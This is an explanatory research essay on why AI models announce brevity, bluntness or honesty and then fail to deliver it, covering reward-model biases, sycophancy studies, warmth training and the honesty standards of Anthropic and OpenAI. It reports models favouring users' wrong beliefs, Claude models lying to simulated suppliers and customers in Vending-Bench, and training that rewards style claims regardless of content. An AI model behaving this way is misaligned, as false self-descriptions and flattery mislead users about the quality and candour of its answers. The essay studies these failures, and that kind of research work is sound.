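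Suppose a reward model gives a long reply 5 points and a short one 4, because the raters it learned from preferred detail. The table shows two ways it might treat the word "briefly" at the start of either reply. All the scores are invented.

| Reply | "Briefly" always earns 1 point | "Briefly" earns 1 point if true, loses 1 if false |
|---|---|---|
| Long, no announcement | 5 | 5 |
| Long, "briefly" | 6 | 4 |
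| Short, no announcement | 4 | 4 |
| Short, "briefly" | 5 | 5 |

If long replies otherwise score higher and announcing brevity always adds to the score, the best-scoring reply announces brevity and then runs long. Training then pushes the model towards a mismatch that no rater asked for. If the announcement instead raises the score of a short reply and lowers the score of a long one, a long reply scores better without it.

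A researcher could find out how a real reward model behaves by scoring all four versions and calculating:

*M* = [*r*(short, announced) − *r*(short, plain)] − [*r*(long, announced) − *r*(long, plain)]

*M* is 0 when the word always earns a point and 2 when the point depends on the length. No published study appears to have measured *M* for style announcements.

### Credit for the claim itself

A rater comparing two similar reviews may prefer the one that opens with "I'll be blunt" because it sounds more candid, without checking whether the criticism is any more direct. A reward model trained on such choices could learn that the phrase predicts approval.

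*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Five reward models scored the same answers in two forms, "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A wrong answer should score higher when hedged, because it is less misleading. All five models scored the unhedged form higher. They were also an average of 22.6 percent less accurate at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

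So a few opening words can change the score of an unchanged answer. But the reward models here penalised the hedge. That could explain why models rarely admit doubt, but not why they would announce a style and fail to deliver it. The hedge also changes how certain the answer sounds, whereas "briefly" doesn't change the rest of the reply.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour accurate statements of confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher labels when those models had identified the right answer. The rank correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35, so the reward models rewarded accurate labels modestly at best. Checking a style announcement should be easier, because the reward model doesn't need to identify the right answer.

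Claiming certainty doesn't always get a reply a better mark from an LLM judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure" to answers, then had LLM judges mark them against a reference answer. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0 percent of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form, 90.1 percent with a claim of certainty and 47.8 percent with an expression of doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8, 94.4 and 91.8 percent. Human judges went by whether the answer was correct. The LLM judges were also asked to mark correctness, so confident wording might still win when raters choose the reply they like better.

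Claims about a text's quality can sway judges in other settings. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a known bias in which LLM judges rate identical text differently when told it is a revised or polished version. This is close to giving credit for a stated quality, though the label describes how someone produced the text rather than its manner, as "I'll be blunt" does.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that could test such claims directly. The study covered five features that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote replies to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to reduce it. Both versions in each pair were therefore the model's rewrites, which limited accidental differences between them. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the versions,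 and the researchers compared their choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4 percent of the pairs. On average, the features, which included jargon, correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two replies used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. Yet jargon was one of the two features on which the reward models disagreed with people most, in more than half of the pairs.

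This suggests that a reward model can turn a slight imbalance in its training data into a strong preference. It could amplify a slight preference for candid-sounding openings in the same way, but the study didn't include claims of candour or brevity.

Researchers could refute this explanation by adding "I'll be blunt" to otherwise unchanged replies and showing that their scores rise no more than with a neutral opening of similar length. They would need the reward model that trained the assistant in question, because reward models differ widely in their biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for differences between high-scoring and low-scoring replies without a preset list, then tests each candidate by rewriting replies, so it might detect a bonus for a phrase that nobody had thought to check. Rewriting can also change other features of a reply (*BiasReducer*, 2026), a problem that adding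 a fixed phrase mostly avoids.

### Different pressures on the opening and the body

Developers may want an assistant to be direct, and a model can do this most easily by announcing directness in its first sentence. If raters also reward thoroughness or agreement, the rest of the reply may become long and gentle. We would expect this combination to produce replies like the bakery one, in which balanced advice follows a "blunt verdict".

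The evidence on length is mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models preferred the wordier version about 60 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, which averaged 171 words, and on padded versions, which averaged 477. An older reward model favoured the padded versions, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. If a language model trained with one of these newer reward models says "briefly" and then answers at length, the cause may be something other than a reward for length.

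The pressure to agree seems more persistent. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the reward models favoured the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models' choices were closer to people's, so some of the pressure may come from what people like rather than from errors in the reward model.

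Training meant to change only tone can also change what a model asserts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

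The paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher for the warm models, but the average increase was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, an unhappy user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees.

The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral ("cold") rewrites, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Asking models to be warm in a system prompt had a similar effect to warmth training, but it was smaller and less consistent.

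These models learned by imitating the rewritten replies, so they lost accuracy without further preference training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that raters may reward warmth over correctness. Fine-tuning for warmth could amplify either pattern.

A model could therefore learn a candid opening from style guidance and an agreeable answer from warmth training, but the study didn't test that combination. Its warm models changed in tone and substance together, and the results for the cold models suggest that training a model to be direct throughout needn't make it less accurate.

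A better test would train several copies of a model with the same guidance to sound direct but different rewards for length and agreement. If all the copies failed equally often to deliver the style they announced, a conflict between the guidance and the rewards would be an unlikely explanation.

### Side effects of training on style

Style training can also affect behaviour it didn't target. Hyojung Han tested this in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* by fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on 519 short Korean replies, mostly in plain prose. The model's typical reply shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the share of replies with bullet points fell from 97.3 to 0.6 percent.

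Han then gave the model 8,139 questions about social groups that didn't contain enough information to answer. The right response was "unknown", but the original model chose a person or group 18.6 percent of the time. To find out what changed this rate, Han trained the model three times on each of four versions of the replies to the same prompts.

| Training replies | Typical reply after training | Average change in answer rate | Spread across three runs |
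|---|---|---|---|
| Short, rewritten in the new style | 115 characters | +0.82 points | 0.88 |
| Long originals (neutral) | 1,294 characters | −1.53 points | 0.21 |
| Originals cut to the length of the style replies | 1,306 characters | −0.49 points | 0.86 |
| Short, with hedges and questions kept | 195 characters | −0.48 points | 4.23 |

The style and neutral versions differed by 2.34 points (95 percent interval 1.18 to 3.60), so the form of the training replies mattered. However, the effect was small, and two of the three style runs weren't clearly different from the original model.

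The cut version was meant to separate style from length, but its result fell between the other two, and cutting the originals had also removed many of their hedges and questions. The final version kept hedges and questions in short replies, but its three runs varied too much to separate style from length. One raised the answer rate by 1.7 points and another lowered it by 2.5. The final version's replies also differed in being more likely to end on a question.

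Models trained on the cut originals still wrote replies of about 1,300 characters, even though their training examples were as short as the style replies. They may have learned how those examples began but not where to stop. Similarly, a model trained on short answers that open with "in short" might learn the phrase but not the length. This is speculation, because Han didn't study announcements.

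Reply length had a clearer effect on a second behaviour, warning users about financial risk. Style training reduced these warnings by about 22 points. When Han told the original and style-trained models to write replies of a set length, the gap fell to 3–5 points at 400 and 800 characters, with no clear gap at 100 or 200. Shorter replies could therefore explain most of the lost warnings. However, Han couldn't confirm afterwards that every set of replies in the financial tests came from the intended model.

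One could test whether style training causes broken announcements by measuring the delivery rate before and after it, with neutral training for comparison. This would take several runs, since repeating the same training gave quite different results here. If the delivery rate fell no more after style training than after neutral training, style training would not explain the broken announcements.

### Words from the guidance text

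The last explanation mainly concerns sincerity markers. Anthropic has published a *constitution*, a long document on the values and character it wants Claude to have. Forum users counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in it and 34 of "honesty". Some users suspect that training on this text produced Claude's habit of writing "genuinely" and "honestly".

There are at least two ways training could lead a model to write "honestly" out of habit rather than because its answer is especially frank. A model that grades replies against the constitution might give higher marks to those that use the document's vocabulary, and reinforcement would then spread those words to replies where they add nothing. Alternatively, repeated exposure to the document might make its words and related ones more likely. In *WaClaude* (2026), the forum user Hauke Hillebrandt favours the second explanation, calling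 it "semantic priming".

Hillebrandt ran some quick tests and reports that they seem to confirm the verbal habit. The post also makes the stronger claim that the constitution made Claude less honest, citing Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. In that test, newer Claude models lied to suppliers and customers more than older ones did.

The evidence for either claim is weak. Hillebrandt compared models that differ in much more than their guidance, and concedes that the causal mechanism is unclear and that greater capability might explain some of the behaviour on Vending-Bench. The dates are uncertain too. Hillebrandt says in one comment that Sonnet 4.5 came before the new constitution and in another that it was trained on it, and part of the timeline came from Claude. At least one user had already noticed the word "genuinely" in conversations with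 Sonnet 4.5.

A word's frequency in the constitution is also a poor predictor of whether it becomes a habit. Hillebrandt's list of unusually common words there includes "hierarchy", "malicious" and "catastrophic", which aren't among the familiar complaints about Claude's style. Some users report that Google's and OpenAI's models also overuse "genuinely", which suggests a cause shared across companies, such as preference training. The habit could also have passed from Claude to the constitution, if a Claude model helped draft it, as some users suspect.

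OpenAI has much better evidence about a different verbal habit, because it could inspect its own training rewards. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin".

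The reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other replies to the same task in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked. As training went on, mentions also increased in replies without the "Nerdy" prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in replies with it. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written replies as training data reinforced the habit.

This shows that a reward for style can accidentally create a verbal habit and spread it to unrelated answers. The case offers little support for the idea that models copy words from their guidance, because the published parts of the "Nerdy" prompt contain instructions to use playful language but don't mention goblins.

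Anthropic could test the constitution hypothesis by training two copies of a model on the same guidance, but replacing "genuinely" and "honestly" with plainer wording in the guidance for one copy. If both copies still used those two words equally often, the constitution's vocabulary wouldn't be the cause.

### Remedies

If reward models give credit for the claim itself, developers can correct them with new training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of replies, exaggerated an unwanted feature in the rejected one, and trained reward models to prefer the other. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, with almost no change in general performance. But it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy, because the models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did.

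Adding "briefly" only to rejected replies would train the reward model to penalize the word even when the answer is short. The new pairs should therefore include some in which both replies make the same announcement but only one delivers the style.

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They find the direction *p* in its activations *h* that separates, for example, hedged from flat answers, and remove it before the model computes the score:

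*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

The method reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. It might cancel a fixed bonus for "I'll be blunt", but it probably wouldn't add a penalty for failing to be blunt, which would depend on the rest of the reply. The method failed to remove the bias towards agreement without also reducing helpful agreement.

When training pressures conflict, developers need to change what training rewards in the body of the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they don't yet know whether either would work. To address side effects of style training, developers could train on complete replies that keep the intended style throughout, then check over several runs how often the model delivers the style it announces.

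Removing a verbal habit may require changing both the rewards and the training data. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also gave its coding tool an instruction against the habit. Anthropic's instruction to avoid "honestly" is a similar stopgap, since it changes only the wording.

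Developers could also penalise the mismatch directly, whatever its cause. During training, a program would detect the announcement, remove it, grade the rest of the reply against it and adjust the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − *λB*

Here *B* is 1 if the reply breaks its announcement and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. In the invented example where "briefly" always earns a point, the long reply would score better without the word if the penalty were more than one point. Liu and colleagues already reward a related match between a model's stated confidence and its consistency.

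Penalizing a model for breaking its announcements seems safer than rewarding it for keeping them, because a reward would encourage it to write "briefly" before every one-line answer. A penalized model might still switch to openings too vague for any grader to mark as broken. The penalty should work best for length, which a program can measure, and less well for bluntness, where the model could learn to exploit the grader's errors.

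The simplest remedy is to drop the announcement. Readers can see that an answer is short, so removing "briefly" loses almost nothing. "I'm not certain" can be useful, but the model should attach that doubt to the claim it concerns. If a product needs an introductory line, the model could write it last, once there is an answer to describe.

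## Is an announcement that is not kept dishonest, and does it affect trust?

Whether a false announcement is dishonest depends on what kind of announcement it is. "This will be short" is a prediction, which can be mistaken. "I'll be brief from now on" is a promise, which the model can break. "I'm not sure" is a report of uncertainty, which can be insincere, while "Honestly" may not assert anything.

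### Mistakes, broken promises and insincere reports

If a model writes "this will be short" and then gives a 400-word answer, it has lied only if it expected to write something long. Otherwise it has made a mistake. Researchers could partly check which it was, because probes can read a rough estimate of a reply's length from the model's activations before the reply begins. If that estimate pointed to a long answer when the model wrote "short", the announcement would conflict with information the model had. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. Even a conflict wouldn't prove a lie, because the model may not use the estimate when it chooses its opening. Models also predict their own replies poorly when asked, so many false announcements are probably mistakes.

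Promises have stricter conditions. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle argued that to promise sincerely, a speaker must commit to doing something that the listener wants and that the speaker wouldn't obviously do anyway. The speaker must also intend to do it and accept an obligation to do it. In the bakery example, the user asked whether the plan was a good idea and may well have preferred a long answer, so "I'll keep this short" was closer to a statement of intention than to a promise. If the user had asked for brevity, the same words would have been much closer to a promise.

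Searle also considered insincere promises, since someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise. He therefore revised the condition to require only that the speaker take responsibility for having the intention. On this view, a user could treat "I'll be brief from now on" as a promise without first settling whether language models have intentions. But someone has to take that responsibility, and it's unclear how a chatbot could. If the system has no memory and so can't keep the promise in later conversations, the company that released it seems a better candidate. Searle himself would probably have denied that the model has any intention, since he argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce one.

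Expressing doubt is insincere if the speaker has none. If a model writes "I'm not sure" before an answer it gives every time it is asked, it misreports its confidence, though perhaps out of habit rather than to mislead.

### Indifference to the truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from both mistakes and lies. He argued that bullshitters don't care whether a statement is true and say it for its effect on the audience, whereas liars pay attention to the truth because they want to steer others away from it.

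One of Frankfurt's examples is a self-description by Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein. After having her tonsils out, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied with disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt grants that this seems an absurd reaction to a figure of speech, but suggests that if Wittgenstein meant it, he was objecting that Pascal hadn't tried to describe her feelings accurately.

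A model that opens with "briefly" whatever the length of its answer resembles Pascal as Wittgenstein saw her. This kind of indifference would leave a statistical trace, because the phrase would be about as common before long answers as before short ones. In the invented sample of 2,000 replies used earlier to explain delivery rates, the model announced brevity in 240 of its 1,120 short replies and 160 of its 880 long ones:

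*P*(announces brevity | short) / *P*(announces brevity | long) = 0.214 / 0.182 ≈ 1.18

A ratio of 1 would mean that the phrase was equally common whether true or false, and this model's ratio is not far from that. However, a model that did predict its length, but badly, would get a similar ratio. Frankfurt's bullshitter is also trying to make an impression, while a model may simply have learned a common phrase. The charge of bullshitting would be stronger if developers found that training had rewarded "I'll be blunt" for sounding candid, regardless of what followed.

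### The case that these phrases are harmless

One view is that a phrase like "in short" marks a change of pace or introduces a conclusion. Readers who know this convention don't form a false belief, so they aren't deceived. Similarly, people end letters with "yours sincerely" without vouching for the contents, and listeners don't feel deceived when a speaker who said "briefly" talks for ten minutes. On this view, Wittgenstein was wrong to complain, and so is anyone who faults a chatbot for writing "in short" and then not being brief.

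Readers can also check many announcements against the answer, so a false "briefly" costs them some time but doesn't leave them misinformed.

Writing "I'll be blunt" might improve the average answer even if the answer that follows is sometimes not blunt. Kocielnik and colleagues' results on stated intentions suggest that writing the phrase could make a model a little blunter.

### The case that they mislead

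Readers can't check candour in the same way. If a review opens with "I'll be unsparing" but contains no serious objection, the writer may trust it more than is justified, conclude that the draft has no serious faults, and stop looking for faults.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of all drafts have a serious fault, and that reviewers never raise a serious objection to a sound draft. If a reviewer reports a share *d* of the serious faults, the chance that a draft has one despite a clean review is:

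*P*(fault | no objection) = (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

Suppose a review reports no serious faults. If the reviewer is unsparing and reports 90 percent of such faults, there is a 9 percent chance that the draft has one. If the reviewer is gentle and reports only 20 percent, the chance is 44 percent. An author who believes a gentle model's claim to be unsparing will therefore put the risk at 9 percent when it is 44 percent, even though every comment in the review may be true.

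The appeal to convention also works only if readers know the convention. Regular users may learn to ignore "honestly", but someone asking a chatbot about a business plan for the first time may take it literally, especially when it precedes praise, as in GPT-4o's reply about the novelty gift. If everyone learns to ignore the word, it can no longer signal that an opinion is frank, even when the model has a good reason to stress this.

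Each argument seems right about different phrases. "Briefly" and "in short" are mostly harmless, because readers can see whether the answer is short. The argument that unkept announcements are deceptive is much stronger for "I'll be unsparing" and "honestly". It is also much stronger for claims about unseen work, such as "I read every file", because Shin's human raters could barely tell from the text whether a model had followed a procedure.

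### Does "to be honest" imply that the rest is less honest?

Some people find "to be honest" off-putting because it suggests that the speaker isn't always honest. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation helps explain why. He argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be truthful and to say no more than they need to. If listeners already assume truthfulness, the phrase adds nothing, so they look for a reason why the speaker included it. One possible reason is that the speaker's other statements were held to a lower standard of honesty. Grice called a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it an *implicature*.

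Others hear the phrase as explaining why the speaker is saying something. "To be honest, the second chapter drags" can mean "I'm telling you this because I want to be honest, not because I want to hurt you." On this reading, the speaker acknowledges social pressure to say something nicer and makes no claim about the honesty of their other sentences. This also explains why "honestly, the meeting is on Tuesday" sounds odd unless somebody had a reason to hide the date.

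The explanatory reading fits people better than it fits current chatbots. A friend who says "honestly" before criticising a chapter has probably felt tempted to be polite. Training that rewards agreement may put a comparable pressure on a model. The word could then be a sign of that pressure, but it wouldn't show that the model resisted it. When a model writes "honestly" before a routine fact, neither reading fits well, and the word is more likely a verbal tic. Anthropic's instruction to avoid the word doesn't settle the dispute, because it is based on how the word comes across.

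### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Its honesty standards apply to *sincere assertions*, which are real first-person claims that something is true, but not to *performative assertions*, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the speaker's views. For example, if a user asks for a persuasive essay or a role-play, Claude can write things it doesn't believe without lying.

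A statement is performative only if both sides know that the speaker doesn't mean it. "I'll be blunt" is conventional, but it doesn't meet that condition when a user has asked for a frank opinion, because the user has good reason to think the model means it. "Honestly" is less clear, because a user may read it as emphasis.

The table applies the constitution's standards to some invented examples of false announcements. The verdicts are interpretations, since Anthropic doesn't discuss these cases in the constitution's section on honesty.

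| False announcement | Closest standard | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not certain", before a claim the model always repeats | Don't convey more or less confidence than you have | Yes |
| "Honestly, I like the plan", when the model rates it poorly | Sincerely assert only what you believe | Yes, because of "I like the plan" |
| "I'll be unsparing", before criticism the model deliberately softens | Don't create false impressions of yourself | Yes |
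| "I'll be unsparing", before criticism that is mild out of habit | Don't create false impressions of yourself | Unclear |
| "This will be short", before 400 words | None | Left open |
| "I'll be brief from now on", then longer replies | None | Left open |

The ban on false impressions is the closest match for a false self-description. Anthropic extends it to technically true statements, selective emphasis and "misleading implicature", so the accuracy of each comment doesn't excuse an unkept "I'll be unsparing". But the ban applies only when Claude tries to create a false impression, and Anthropic also defines deception as an attempt. If "unsparing" is only a habitual phrase, there may have been no attempt. A passage against "deceptively sandbagging" also requires intent, since it covers intentionally giving a weaker answer while implying that it's the best Claude can do.

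Calibration depends less on intent. A model that expresses more doubt than it has conveys the wrong confidence, even if unintentionally. The honesty section lists seven properties, including truthfulness, calibration and transparency, but none covers keeping promises or forecasting accurately.

Anthropic also counts "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. If the model avoided a verdict in the bakery reply to spare the user's feelings, the answer would fail this standard even without its blunt opening. If the decision really was balanced, only the opening was at fault. Anthropic also tells Claude not to act against reasoning it has completed. A model that settled on a harsh verdict in its hidden reasoning and then wrote a mild one would break that rule, even though the user couldn't see the contradiction.

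For borderline requests, Anthropic advises Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices." The same exercise works for announcements of style. If a model opens 1,000 reviews with "I'll be unsparing" and softens 600 of them, the policy misleads many people, even if no single reply was meant to deceive. A developer who knew these figures and left the habit alone would be harder to excuse than the model.

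### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI reorganised its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026 around five values, introduced in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A false "I'm not certain" would break this standard, as would a false claim to have read fifty files. "I'm being blunt" is arguably also a claim about what the model is doing. A forecast such as "this will be short" is harder to classify because it concerns something the model hasn't done yet.

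OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance in the same update. With fewer specific rules about the manner of an answer, the general principle of honesty becomes more important for announcements. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't want its models to say what they think people want to hear. This rule covers flattery in the body of a reply, however the reply opens.

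In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were user-level rules and "Express uncertainty" was a guideline (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Users can explicitly override a user-level rule, while context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged in October and the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A user who asks for nothing but praise could therefore get it without being deceived, much as with Anthropic's performative assertions, but a user who asked for a frank review and got praise labelled as frank has not agreed to be given only praise.

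Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its models fully meet its standards. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well models follow it. The *Model Spec* covers much more than honesty, including conflicting instructions and sensitive topics, so a model could do better overall on these tests without making fewer false announcements.

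### How readers respond to stated doubt

Announcing doubt can change how readers use an answer, which suggests they don't treat such announcements as empty convention. In a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the engine and agreed with its answers less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's mistakes, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

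Because a few words of self-description can change what people do with an answer, false doubt could do harm by making readers reject a correct answer that the model would have repeated every time. In contrast, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, and warned that people would rely too much on wrong answers.

Later work suggests that stating doubt does not always make readers more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on showing uncertainty at different levels of detail. When the display marked uncertainty for individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more often but became no better at detecting its errors, possibly because marking some words as doubtful made the others look dependable. A single rating for the whole output, the closest equivalent to an opening disclaimer, made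 people less confident in their own final answers.

A third display attached uncertainty to relations within the answer. People who saw it clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI, although they didn't agree with it more often. The researchers suggest that such displays may encourage people to rely on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere. The worry about the author who stops looking for faults after an "unsparing" review is analogous, but the displays contained information about uncertainty, whereas "I'll be unsparing" contains none about the draft.

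### Trust in assistants that take the user's side

People can also trust an assistant more when its advice is worse for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done, and found that the models did so about 50 percent more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 percent of these cases.

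The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. They saw a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with the human consensus that the person was wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

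| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

In both experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. *Science* published an expanded version of the study in 2026, with 2,405 participants.

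The smaller effects in the live conversations are probably the better guide to ordinary use, though they still concern what people said they would do, not what they did. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which may explain the effects. Its users may not have noticed the omission, just as a writer can't tell which faults a gentle review left out.

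Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the replies to imagined conflicts sounded human or machine-like. The effects held in both styles, so agreement itself seems to have mattered more than this difference in style. The researchers didn't test replies that claimed to be candid, and whether "honestly" would have increased trust further is therefore unknown. Still, their results show that users' trust is a poor guide to whether a model has been frank with them.

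### Announced candour has not been tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether announcing candour makes people trust a model's answer more, so the harm is inferred from related findings. Stated doubt changes how much people rely on an answer, and people tend to trust models that agree with them, so it is plausible that "I'll be blunt" makes mild criticism or praise more convincing. But users who are tired of hearing that a chatbot is being honest may trust it less, and could then dismiss sound criticism because of the phrase.

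To test whether the announcement affects trust, researchers could plant a serious fault in a piece of work and give people the same review of it with and without "I'll be unsparing". The review would not mention the fault. Asking how much people trust the review would be useful, but it is more important to measure whether they find the fault themselves.
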